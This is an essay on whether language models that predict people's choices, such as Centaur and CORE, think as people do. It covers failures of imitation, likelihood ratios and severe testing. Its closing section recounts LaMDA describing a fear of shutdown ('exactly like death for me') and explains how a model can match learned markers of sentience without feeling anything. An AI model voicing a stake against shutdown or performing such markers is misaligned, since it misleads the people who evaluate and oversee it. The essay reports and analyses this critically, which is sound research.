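where n is the number of payoffs so far. After the second payoff, this gives 4 + (8 − 4)/2 = 6, and after the third, 6 + (3 − 6)/3 = 5. The two players will agree on every estimate forever. If they choose machines by their estimates, no record of their choices, however long, can tell them apart.

Other evidence could distinguish the two players. Only the first player can say what the second payoff was, and only the first should struggle as the list gets longer. Predicting people's choices more accurately wouldn't show which player they resemble, so a psychologist would have to test their memory or measure their time and effort.

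*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring human-like mechanisms from human-level behavior. Someone who makes this inference then explains the machine's output with the theory that explains people's. The paper compares the fallacy to inferring from flight that an airplane works like a bird. Lin's term for nearly the same error is "alignment as explanation".

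A supporter of the ambitious claim can reasonably reply that many mechanisms fit one experiment, but fewer fit 160, and fewer still also fit new ones. Similarly, an airplane and a bird both fly, but a test that included perching on a branch would distinguish them. *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025) traces the trust in such models to the idea that predicting something well is a sign of having captured its causes.

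The reply is unconvincing because researchers know quite a lot about how Centaur works, beyond its predictions, and some of that is plainly unlike a person. Centaur can consult the text of an entire session at every choice, whereas people can hold only about three or four items in mind at once. It also reads sentences about the pictures or flashing letters that participants saw. Orr and colleagues note that nobody had tested people on the text versions of the experiments, a test that would show whether the translation into text alone changes how they behave.

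Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, report that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways under simple changes to an experiment because it lacks even the most basic human cognitive limits. They also argue that nobody had tested it severely, meaning on the effects that matter most for deciding between theories. If that is right, the 160 experiments rule out fewer rival mechanisms than their number suggests.

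Da Pelo and colleagues tried to demonstrate the fallacy by experiment. They gave the two-step task to five general-purpose models with no special training on Psych-101, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' average penalties ranged from 0.54 to 0.58, compared with 0.51 for Centaur. Da Pelo and colleagues call these results comparable, but four of the five models were significantly worse than Centaur by their own approximate test. They also estimated the probabilities differently from Binz and colleagues.

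A bigger problem is that, before each choice, the models could read a file listing which aliens would hand over treasure in that round. People playing the game learn this only afterwards. When Da Pelo and colleagues withheld the outcomes from two of the models, the penalties rose to 0.67 and 0.69, close to the 0.69 of a coin toss. So the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary language model can do what Centaur does with the same information.

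Their brain experiment has a similar weakness. They asked three models to write out activity levels for 14 brain regions at each choice, and the answers correlated with real scans at between 0.86 and 0.93. But they had shown the models an example list, and they acknowledge that the models may have reproduced a stable profile in which some regions are always more active than others. They also warn against comparing these figures with Centaur's peak of about 0.37, which measures something else. The experiment does show that a process clearly unlike a brain can produce a high correlation with brain data.

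Finally, they scored Centaur against four requirements taken from research on how people perform the two-step task. Centaur met one, keeping information available between the first choice and the outcome. It failed the other three, which were updating its parameters after each outcome, explicitly calculating where each ship is likely to go, and having a limited memory. The checklist shows where Centaur departs from the standard theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is right. The equations based on that theory predicted people's choices less well than Centaur did.

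The weakness of these experiments doesn't make the inference any less of a fallacy, as the example of the two slot machine players shows. The results of Oh and Gobet also illustrate the fallacy, although they were studying a different question. Their models came from four families and differed greatly in size, yet on familiar experiments one with 0.6 billion parameters could match their re-creation of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. It would be rash to assume that these models all do the same thing inside, even though they are closely related.

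### From prediction to theory

A theory should also exclude some kinds of behavior. For example, Orr and colleagues say that no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to retrieve simply because time has passed. A network of Centaur's design could probably learn that pattern from invented data as readily as it learns real forgetting. Centaur predicts human memory because it was trained on human data, and nothing in its design rules out other patterns.

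Orr and colleagues are asking what Centaur's network could have learned from something other than people, which would require training copies of it on impossible data. An earlier result from Binz and colleagues doesn't answer this question, because it concerns what Centaur does after learning from people. In that experiment, people had to predict the moves of either a human player or an artificial one. Centaur, like the original participants, did much better with the human, at 64 percent accuracy compared with 35 percent.

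Centaur can help psychologists build a theory without being one itself. Binz and colleagues demonstrated this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to generate a possible description of participants' strategy: count the positive ratings and, if the products are tied, follow the most reliable expert. Written as a formula, this rule fitted people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur, with a misfit score of 181.7 compared with Centaur's 72.5.

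The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed. In all of them, the person had picked the product that had fewer positive ratings but was approved by a more reliable expert. So they replaced the strict rule with a weighted mix of counting positive ratings and following the best expert. The new formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and anyone can read it. Centaur's success showed that these choices were predictable, so the researchers knew where to look. How Centaur predicted them didn't matter for that purpose. Oh and Gobet recommend using their own models in a similar way, to estimate how much of people's behavior any theory could predict.

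Centaur's creators have come closest to replying by building another model. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, October 2026) classes Centaur among black-box models and introduces an alternative called CORE, built from principles that psychologists already used. Like Centaur, CORE takes transcripts of experiments as input, but as strings of speech sounds, and it was never trained on ordinary text. It has several layers of memory in which old associations fade. Each layer stores only the difference between its input and what the memory had predicted, so CORE learns from errors, like the second slot machine player.

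Binz and Schulz trained CORE on about 7 million choices from 137 experiments. It has roughly a hundred-thousandth as many parameters as Centaur, yet it predicted new sessions better in 47 of 62 studies. Its total penalty was 262,572, compared with 389,151 for Centaur (lower is better). This result supports psychological principles less strongly than it appears to. The published Centaur was trained on an earlier, smaller collection, so CORE may have had the advantage of training on more of the experiments. A standard network with a matched configuration but without CORE's special memory also beat Centaur, with a penalty of 329,043.

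CORE beat that standard network in all 62 studies, which is better evidence for CORE's design. Binz and Schulz also removed CORE's components one at a time. Removing the stack of layers raised the penalty by 98,916. Making the memory store whatever arrived, instead of the prediction errors, raised it by only 4,423, or less than 2 percent. The data thus support having several layers, which most modern networks have anyway, much more strongly than learning from errors, which is the more distinctively psychological idea.

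Better predictions don't exempt CORE from the ascription fallacy. But its designers can say what each part is for, so researchers can test each part against people's behavior. For example, one component of CORE's memory fades much faster at the boundary between two games than it does during a game. If human memory works like that, people should forget more of the old payoffs when a new game is announced than after an equally long pause within a game. Researchers can't derive such a prediction from Centaur until someone works out what its parameters do.

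CORE also makes it harder to believe that Centaur shares people's mechanism. The two models are built very differently, and CORE, which was not trained on books, predicts people better on most of the studies. A psychologist who inferred mechanism from prediction would have concluded in 2025 that people share Centaur's mechanism, and in 2026 that they share CORE's. The ambitious claim that a model shares people's mechanism has no good support at present.

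The modest claim fares better, and CORE may help to test it. In simulations, CORE reproduced 50 of 67 effects from the original experiments, including all 11 on exploration but only 7 of 12 on language and social judgment. It missed a framing effect in moral dilemmas, for example. Binz and Schulz suspect that tasks of this kind depend on knowledge people bring to the laboratory, which CORE had no chance to acquire. Models trained on ordinary text do show framing effects, at least on the outbreak problem. Someone could train a network of CORE's design on ordinary text first and see whether the missing effects appear. If they did, it would be good evidence that a network can learn them from text, whether or not it works like a brain.

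## The case for studying where and how the imitation fails

Dearnaley proposed studying when, where, and how language models fail to imitate people, whereas researchers who build models of the mind usually treat such mismatches as defects to remove. He expected the mismatches to become rarer as models improved, but he found them more interesting than another list of similarities between models and people.

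When a model answers just as people do, the answer looks the same whatever mechanism produced it. When it answers as no person would, it can't simply be repeating a human habit, so the cause must lie in how developers built, trained or ran the network. Such an answer is like the blur in a photograph, which is evidence about the camera rather than the person in the picture.

A model that repeats a common human mistake is imitating people accurately, so avoiding that mistake is a failure of imitation even if the model's answer is correct.

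### Simulated crowds that know too much

Both appeared in one experiment on the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of many people's guesses to center on the truth. In the classic example, which Francis Galton described in 1907, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds, but the median was 9 pounds off.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) created 1,500 imaginary participants by combining titles with surnames. In a prompt, Ms. Huang might have to answer a question without looking anything up, guessing if unsure, and the model would fill in her number. Five of the questions came from an earlier study of 52 people. The table gives the median answer, with the width of the middle half of the answers in brackets.

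| Question | Correct answer | People | GPT-3 base model | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (180) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminum, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) | 660 (0) |
| 100 °C in Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) | 212 (0) |
| Speed of sound, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 340 (2) | 343 (0) |
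| Earth days in a Martian year | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 366 (322) | 687 (0) |

The figures come from Aher and colleagues. The last two columns show successive OpenAI models that had gone through post-training. On the length of a Martian year, people's median answer was the length of an Earth year, and text-davinci-002 came within a day of it, with a similar spread. This looks like a copied human error. With its successor, most of the 1,500 simulated participants gave the correct answer of exactly 687 days, and most also gave the melting point of aluminum to the degree, which no random group of people would do.

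Aher and colleagues suspected that the cause was post-training, which rewards truthful answers. The base model's scattered answers fit this explanation, though OpenAI hadn't published enough about the models to confirm it. The base model didn't imitate people accurately either. Its answers about bones were about three times as spread out as people's, and its answers about the speed of sound were less than half as spread out.

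A crowd whose members all know the answer is useless for studying the wisdom of crowds, because there are no individual errors to cancel out. Such unrealistic accuracy can also spoil fiction. When Aher and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who dreams of going to the moon, the girl in the story divided 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour, partly on her fingers and toes, and got 3,982 hours.

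These models are now obsolete, but excessive accuracy isn't, as the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested on gambles show.

Knowing more than people do doesn't seem to explain most of the models' mismatches in everyday reasoning, however. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 258 experiments on how people reason about objects, causes, other people and morality, and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. On the eleven experiments with published accuracy scores, people averaged 79 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73 percent, a difference that could be chance. Gemini also resembled people more closely on the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. But Wu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that people do well, so mismatches caused by a model knowing too much would be hard to find in their collection.

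### The same answer a thousand times

In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran text-davinci-003 on 14 studies from Many Labs 2, the replication project that Saynova and colleagues also used. They ran each study about 1,000 times at a temperature of one. In six of the studies, nearly every run gave the same answer to a central question, leaving too little variation to analyze. The researchers had registered their plans in advance and admit they hadn't anticipated this.

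The researchers called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model treated questions of taste and morality as if each had one right answer. One of the six studies they couldn't analyze asked whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and another offered a choice between $50 and a kiss from a favorite movie star. In the other eight, the model reproduced three of the original findings, sometimes greatly exaggerating them. For example, people tend to judge an expensive scarf as a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even when the coat costs more. The effect size was 0.78 for people in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 for the model.

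When asked about its politics, the model called itself conservative in 99.6 percent of runs, but it called itself liberal in 99.3 percent after Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options. Its answers about moral values leaned to the right in both cases. People's answers also depend somewhat on the order of the options, but hardly anyone switches political sides because of it. The model seems to have chosen an option by its position on the list, and the label was no evidence of the values of the character it was portraying.

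Newer models still give more uniform answers than people do. Wu and colleagues asked several of them the same questions repeatedly at a temperature of one and compared the variation in their answers with the variation among people. GPT-5.2 showed 72 percent of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38 percent, Gemma 4 14 percent and Claude Opus 10 percent. The large differences between models suggest that next-token prediction alone doesn't explain the uniformity. Post-training is a likelier cause, given what Hu and colleagues found when they compared base models with the assistants made from them.

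### A shave for a village elder

Models can also fail by giving too much weight to familiar wording. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 of the 464 moral scenarios on which GPT-3.5's ratings had correlated with people's at 0.95. They changed a few words, or even a single letter, in each so that it looked almost the same but meant something quite different. They predicted that the changes would affect people's ratings more than the models'.

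The 374 American participants rated either the original scenarios or the new ones on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The researchers told both people and models that any strange wording was intentional.

| What the person did, with the change | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
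| Closed the elevator on an elderly neighbor → an elderly mosquito | −2.4 → 1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |
| Found an expensive briefcase and looked for its owner → its key | 3.4 → −0.5 | 3.6 → 3.7 |
| Campaigned to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

Across all 30 scenarios in Schröder and colleagues' study, the rewording moved people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Ratings from GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur moved by 0.75, 1.18 and 1.25. All four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more on the original texts, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. Centaur's extra training on human choices made it no better at this than Llama.

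Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalize to text that looks similar, not to text that means something similar. Their results support a weaker version of this claim. GPT-4o-mini's ratings did reflect that the traps were for rats, and Llama's and Centaur's ratings shifted more than half as far as people's did, so meaning had some effect on the models' answers. People's ratings of the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners also varied enormously, and some participants may have missed the changed word, as the models seem to have done.

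Altered false-belief stories exposed a similar weakness. Schröder and colleagues recount how the psychologist Michal Kosinski found that language models handled the standard stories about as well as nine-year-olds. Other researchers, they report, then changed small details, such as making a container transparent. If a bag labeled "chocolate" contains popcorn, someone who has seen only the label will expect chocolate, but if the bag is transparent, they can see the popcorn. The models ignored such changes and gave absurd answers, attributing a false belief to a character who had no reason to hold it. Young children who fail the standard story typically make the opposite mistake and assume that the character knows what they know.

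The models in the moral study date from 2023 and 2024, so the best current models may no longer make the beard and mosquito errors. But Wu and colleagues found that newer models are too literal in another way. In one example, a friend asks Fred whether his new laptop was expensive, and Fred says, "It cost $51." The 66 human participants gave a price of exactly $51 only about a 19 percent chance and spread the rest over other prices, including $500 and $1,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave $51 a 100 percent chance every time, and GPT-5.2 gave it about 80 percent on average. Claude Opus 4.7 gave it at least 90 percent in half of its runs and rated all the prices as equally likely in the other half. The models interpreted the words correctly, but they did not allow, as people do, for the possibility that Fred didn't mean exactly what he said.

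### Predicting failures from the training objective

Park and colleagues discovered the failure by accident. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) wanted to predict where models would fail. They argue that tests designed for people tend to reveal what models share with people and to miss weaknesses that only models have. They suggest starting from the problem a system developed to solve, as biologists do. For example, Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds and digs them up months later. It has a better memory for places than the related scrub jay, which depends much less on buried food.

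Language models are trained to predict internet text. If they still rely on that skill when doing other tasks, they should be more accurate when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. It is a good test because decoding only requires counting back, which works just as well for gibberish as for a sensible sentence. But GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, it was correct 97 percent of the time for likely answers and 53 percent for unlikely ones.

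McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over 100 times more common online than ciphers that shift each letter by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. When the shift was 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The first four words have the right number of letters, but none of the later words do. A person who miscounted would be much more likely to get a few letters wrong than to write a different sentence. GPT-4 could also multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it gave a wrong answer when asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31.

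Third, they predicted that the likelihood of the input would have a weaker effect. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in the common cipher, it got 21 percent of the likely ones right and 11 percent of the unlikely ones.

The likelihood of a sentence as English text can interfere with a task like decoding. Suppose the network's rough attempt at decoding leaves two candidates, and the coded letters favor the right one by 20 to 1. If both are equally common in English text, the right answer has a 95 percent chance. If the wrong one is 50 times more common, the odds become 20 to 50, and the right answer's chance falls to 29 percent. If the network decoded perfectly, the evidence from the letters would be so strong that how common the sentences are wouldn't matter. The effect should therefore shrink as models get better at the task.

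*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, was much better than earlier models at rare versions of tasks, and often did as well on them as on the common versions. But its accuracy on a cipher task still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did much better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

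They also counted the tokens that o1 used while working out each answer. It made acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9 versus 100 percent), but it used far more tokens. Token counts may reveal a weakness that no longer shows up in a model's answers, much as psychologists use reaction times to detect difficulties that don't show up as errors.

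These predictions are much more specific than Dearnaley's argument that human-like results were bound to appear, though McCoy and colleagues derived them from the same fact about training. However, they deliberately chose tasks on which the models would make errors, so the low scores are weak evidence of the models' general ability, and the useful evidence comes from comparing matched versions of a task. Sensitivity to probability may also be less alien than it seems. GPT-4 looks fairly normal next to someone reversing a list of words in their head, who would probably also do better if the result made a sensible sentence. It looks odd next to someone using pencil and paper, for whom the difference should almost vanish.

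### Failures caused by the test

A model may answer badly because of how researchers asked the question. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that assuming a model lacks an ability because it did badly on a test is a form of anthropocentric bias, since something incidental to that ability may have caused the failure. They also criticize dismissing a model's success because its method differs from the one people use.

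One incidental obstacle is the order in which a model has to write its answer and its reasoning. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) explains that a prompt that asks for the conclusion first makes the model commit to an answer before generating the reasoning that should inform it. Park and colleagues asked for a single letter with no explanation. Wu and colleagues asked for an answer followed by a brief reason, although models with a thinking mode could reason beforehand. Human participants can think before they answer in either format.

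How uniform a model's answers appear can depend heavily on the method. Wu and colleagues measured the distance between Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and people's on a scale from 0, for a perfect match, to 1. When they used ten separate replies to each question, the median distance in the text experiments was 0.29. When they asked Gemini to estimate how a group of people would answer, it fell to 0.11. Two halves of the human sample typically differed by 0.05. The network evidently contains a good deal of information about how people vary, but its default character is a poor substitute for a group of people because its own replies vary little.

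This objection weakens claims about missing abilities more than it weakens Dearnaley's proposal. He wanted to know where the replica differs from a person, and a model whose political answers change with the order of the options does differ, whatever it might be capable of under a better prompt.

### One failure, several causes

Identifying which part of the system caused a failure is harder. In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, people and models saw an object under a cloth and had to match it to one of two uncovered objects. Of the 29 people, 97 percent recognized a bicycle, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 chose a table every time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in nine runs out of ten. The models might have seen the picture badly, known too little about how cloth hangs, or just matched the outline.

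Gemini explained its answer by saying that the cloth showed a flat surface with four legs, which suggests that it matched the outline. But it's risky to rely on a reason that a model gives after its answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* cites research that found models in commercial use inventing justifications after the fact at rates of 7 to 13 percent. A better check would be to change one thing at a time, for instance by describing the folds of the cloth in words.

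Variation between runs sometimes helps explain why a model's answers differ from people's. In a third example, pirates land on an island and walk straight to the place where they dig, passing close to a map without picking it up. Forty people judged that the pirates already knew where the treasure was, with an average rating of 82 out of 100. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 averaged 28 and 36. At least for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, the low ratings probably come from misreading the picture rather than from a failure to reason about what others know. GPT-5.2 wrongly described the pirates as making a detour to get the map. Gemini gave ratings of 80 to 85 in the runs where it described the scene correctly, and 20 to 30 in others.

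Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do badly on the same experiments, and Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of shared limitations. The two models come from different companies, so an accident of one company's training is a less likely explanation. But they share an initial training objective and probably much of their training text, and they were given the same prompts. The cipher results are better evidence for a particular cause, because McCoy and colleagues varied the likelihood of the answer while keeping the task the same.

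### Finding the failures

Wu and colleagues found the laptop, bicycle and pirate examples by ranking questions by how far the strongest models' answers were from a clear human consensus. They present these examples as illustrations, which shouldn't be taken as typical. In one experiment from the research that produced the pirate example, Gemini's average answers closely matched people's, with a squared correlation of 0.84.

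Two groups of people don't match each other perfectly either. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with new participants, the squared correlation between the new and original averages was 0.84. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and the original averages, it was 0.62. In three of the 15 experiments, Gemini matched the original participants better than the new participants did. In two experiments with videos, its squared correlations were only 0.21 and 0.15, compared with 0.92 and 0.82 for the new participants. Without the repeats, a researcher couldn't have told which of Gemini's departures were failures and which were within the normal disagreement between two groups of people.

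It is therefore hard to follow Dearnaley's advice without also running many of the studies he called a waste. Before the experiment on crowds, Aher and colleagues tried three others, on splitting money, judging confusing sentences and obeying orders to give electric shocks. They used models up to text-davinci-002, and the largest gave broadly human results in all three. In the shock experiment, 75 of 100 simulated participants continued to the highest voltage, compared with 26 of the 40 people in Stanley Milgram's original. The argument that these three were bound to succeed applies equally to the experiment on crowds, since guessing badly is also human behaviour.

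## How much an expected result can teach

A framing effect that everyone expected can still be good evidence, depending on what the researcher wants to know. The same answers may be strong evidence that a model copies people well but very weak evidence that it thinks as they do.

### Likelihood ratios

A wet street in the morning suggests that it rained overnight. But if a cleaning truck sprays the street every night, the street would be wet either way, so its wetness is no evidence of rain. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first of these probabilities divided by the second. Multiplying the old odds on the hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

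Suppose a researcher gives the outbreak problem to a new model and finds a framing effect. Before the test, the researcher thought it equally likely that the model reaches its answers as people do or that it only imitates them. Suppose also that a model that shared the human mechanism would show the effect with a probability of 0.9, and that a mere imitator would show it with a probability of 0.8 because, as Dearnaley argued, copying people includes copying their errors. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, so even odds become 1.125 to 1. The researcher's belief in a shared mechanism rises only from 0.50 to 0.53.

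A colleague uses the same answers to judge whether the model imitates people accurately on problems of this kind. If it does, it will show the effect with a probability of 0.9, compared with only 0.2 if it doesn't, since an inaccurate imitation could go wrong in many ways, such as ignoring the wording or always choosing option A. The ratio of these probabilities is now 4.5, so the colleague's belief that the imitation is accurate rises from 0.50 to 0.82.

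The result would be even stronger evidence on Trott's question, which is what a learner can pick up from text alone. If text didn't contain enough information to produce a framing effect, a network trained only on text would almost never show one.

Ten weak tests, such as ten framing studies, provide much less than ten times the evidence of one, because their results aren't independent. If they were independent and each had a ratio of 1.125, human-like results in all ten would multiply the odds of a shared mechanism by about 3.2 and raise the belief in it from 0.50 to 0.76. But an imitator that has passed nine such tests is probably a good one, so it will very likely pass the tenth too, and the ratio for each new test gets closer to 1.

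### Expected information

Before running a test, a researcher can work out how much it is likely to teach. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Someone who believes a hypothesis with probability p has an uncertainty of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is 1 bit when the probability of "yes" is 0.50 and about 0.29 bits when it is 0.95. The expected information from a test is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it, weighting each outcome by its probability.

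For the colleague who started with a probability of 0.50 for fidelity, a human-like result has a probability of 0.55 and leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty. Any other result has a probability of 0.45 and leaves 0.50 bits. The average is 0.60 bits, down from 1 bit before the test, so the colleague can expect to gain 0.40 bits. If earlier studies had already raised the colleague's belief to 0.95, the expected gain from the same test, with the same ratio of 4.5, would be only 0.09 bits, because there would be less left to find out.

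| Hypothesis | Belief before | After a human-like result | After any other result | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model shares the human mechanism | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| The imitation is accurate | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| The imitation is accurate (already well supported) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

The table supports a good part of what Dearnaley said. If a model is already known to be a good copy, one more success only raises belief from 0.95 to 0.99, and few people would fund a study for that. A failure is more instructive because it lowers belief from 0.95 to 0.70. Even on the question of mechanism, a failure moves belief further than a success does.

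But the 0.95 has to come from earlier studies of the kind he called a waste, and it doesn't carry over easily to new material. On SimBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on one set of moral dilemmas and worse than an even guess on its companion set. Anyone who had seen only the good score and given the model a 0.95 chance of doing well on the other set would have been badly wrong. A researcher studying a new population or a new kind of question is often closer to the second row of the table than to the third.

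A researcher also can't decide to run only the tests that the model will fail. In the third row, the model gives a human-like answer 86.5 percent of the time, and the figure of 0.09 bits already accounts for the chance that it won't. Researchers can learn more by choosing tests that the model might well fail, as McCoy and colleagues did when they worked out from the training objective which ciphers would give GPT-4 trouble.

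A failure doesn't show what caused it. After one failure, the colleague in the third row should still assign a probability of 0.70 to the imitation being generally accurate and something having gone wrong in this particular test. The other 0.30 covers every way in which the imitation could be poor. Suppose there are three: post-training distorted the answers, the training text contained too little of the relevant behavior, or the model was responding to the order of the options. If all three make a failure equally probable, each rises from just under 0.02 to about 0.10, but their relative probabilities don't change. Gemini's low ratings for the pirates, for example, didn't show their cause, and only its descriptions of the scene suggested that it had misread the picture. To tell causes apart, researchers need experiments in which the causes lead to different results.

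### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks a high likelihood ratio isn't enough. In *Severe Testing* (2025), she argues that data support a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with them and would very probably have done worse on the test had it been false. A test that meets the second condition is severe. In the example above, an inaccurate imitation would fail the framing test 80 percent of the time, so it is a fairly severe test of fidelity. A model that only imitates would fail it just 20 percent of the time, so it is not a severe test of shared mechanism.

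So far the two approaches agree, but they differ when the comparison leaves out a serious rival hypothesis. Mayo takes an example from three defenders of likelihood ratios. Someone sees a white swan and compares two hypotheses, that 90 percent of swans are white and that all swans are black. A white swan is impossible under the second hypothesis, so the ratio in favor of the first is infinite. Yet one white swan hardly tests the first hypothesis, since it would also fit if 30 or 60 percent of swans were white.

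Researchers studying language models can easily make the same mistake. A standard significance test checks whether the difference between the gain and loss wordings could be due to chance, and a gap as wide as Llama 4 Maverick's could not be. That rules out a model that ignores wording, which is the black swan here, but it doesn't rule out imitation, so a researcher can't conclude from it that the model has human-like attitudes to loss.

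Mayo's other objection concerns selection. Suppose a laboratory tries ten classic experiments on a model and publishes only the most human-like result. An inaccurate imitator with a 0.2 probability of passing each experiment has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89, probability of passing at least one, and an accurate imitator is practically certain to pass at least one. The likelihood ratio for the laboratory having a human-like result to report is therefore about 1.12, but a reader who doesn't know about the other nine experiments will think it is 4.5. Someone who prefers likelihood ratios can also calculate the right figure, but only if the laboratory reports that it ran the other nine.

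There is some reason to think this kind of selection happens. In *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue that researchers comparing neural networks with people rarely try to disprove the similarity, even though an opaque network may solve a task in several quite different ways. They partly blame peer review, reporting that reviewers often ask for "solutions", meaning networks that resemble people, and are less interested in results showing that a network doesn't.

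Selection can also affect Dearnaley's side of the argument. Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard, who pointed out that for any hypothesis there is always a rival that fits the data better, namely that things had to turn out as they did. Someone who calls a human-like result inevitable only after seeing it is using this kind of hypothesis.

*Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* objects to the whole approach because we can't know how likely a false hypothesis was to fail a test unless we know all the alternatives to it in advance. Nobody can list every process by which a network with billions of parameters might produce a framing effect, so the objection seems right to the extent that no test of a language model can be severe in an absolute sense. But a researcher can still ask whether the hypothesis would probably fail the test if one of the alternatives people have actually proposed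 were true. For hypotheses about mechanism, imitation is always one of those alternatives.

In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, Mayo (2026) describes a test that does catch an alternative. People and image-recognition networks both learn to sort objects into categories from labeled examples. The categories depend on how an object's parts are arranged, such as which part is above the other, but nobody tells the learners this. On new objects with the familiar arrangement, the networks seem to do as well as people. The experimenters then swap the positions of the parts. People usually say the object's category has changed, but the networks don't change their answer, because they had been classifying objects by their parts alone. More tests with the original arrangement would not have revealed this, no matter how many were run.

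Jeffrey Bowers replied to that post with an example about Centaur. He and his colleagues changed the materials of the experiments instead of checking how well Centaur predicted data that its developers had held back. In a test of short-term memory, where people can repeat about seven digits, Centaur often repeated 256 correctly. In a test of reaction time, it could respond accurately with a reported time of one millisecond, or whatever time they asked for.

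*Nature* turned down their commentary. According to Bowers's comment on Mayo's post, the editor wrote that Centaur's developers had acknowledged that it wasn't a theory, and that nobody should expect it to match people in extreme situations. The editor has a point about reaction times of one millisecond, but it's hard to see a list of eight or more digits as an extreme situation for a model of human memory. Another journal objected that the result might change with different training data. That may well be true of future models, but it isn't a defense of the published one.

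The digit test is a severe test of the claim that Centaur shares the limits of human memory, because a network without those limits would very probably recall more than seven digits, as Centaur did. If Centaur had stopped at seven, the result would have been harder to interpret, because a network trained on enough transcripts of people forgetting digits might also stop at about seven without sharing the limit. So the test could refute a shared limit fairly convincingly but could not have established one.

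### The gaming problem

Evidence gets weaker still when a model was trained on descriptions of the signs researchers are looking for. Philosophers who study sentience, the capacity to feel, have thought about this more than psychologists, partly because of an incident in 2022. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA had feelings and needed protection. LaMDA's replies in one conversation had described a deep fear of being turned off and included the sentence "It would be exactly like death for me." Google called his claims wholly unfounded and fired him for breaking its data security rules.

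Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discuss the case in an essay carried by York University's YFile (2023). They begin with animals. Scientists can't observe animals' feelings directly either, so they look for markers of pain. An animal may nurse a wound until it heals, give up something it values to avoid a harmful stimulus if the stimulus is severe enough, or come to prefer a place where it received a painkiller. No single marker is decisive, but together they can make a strong case, much as several symptoms support a diagnosis. Evidence like this has changed opinions about octopuses, crabs and lobsters, which British law now recognizes as sentient.

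*Testing for Sentience in AI* (Birch, 2024) states explicitly that the method assumes the markers, taken together, are much more likely to occur with sentience than without it (a high likelihood ratio). This is probably true for crabs, which have never read a list of pain markers and have nothing to gain from matching one. But a language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing about feelings, including what people find convincing when others describe theirs, so it could produce the same descriptions whether or not it felt anything.

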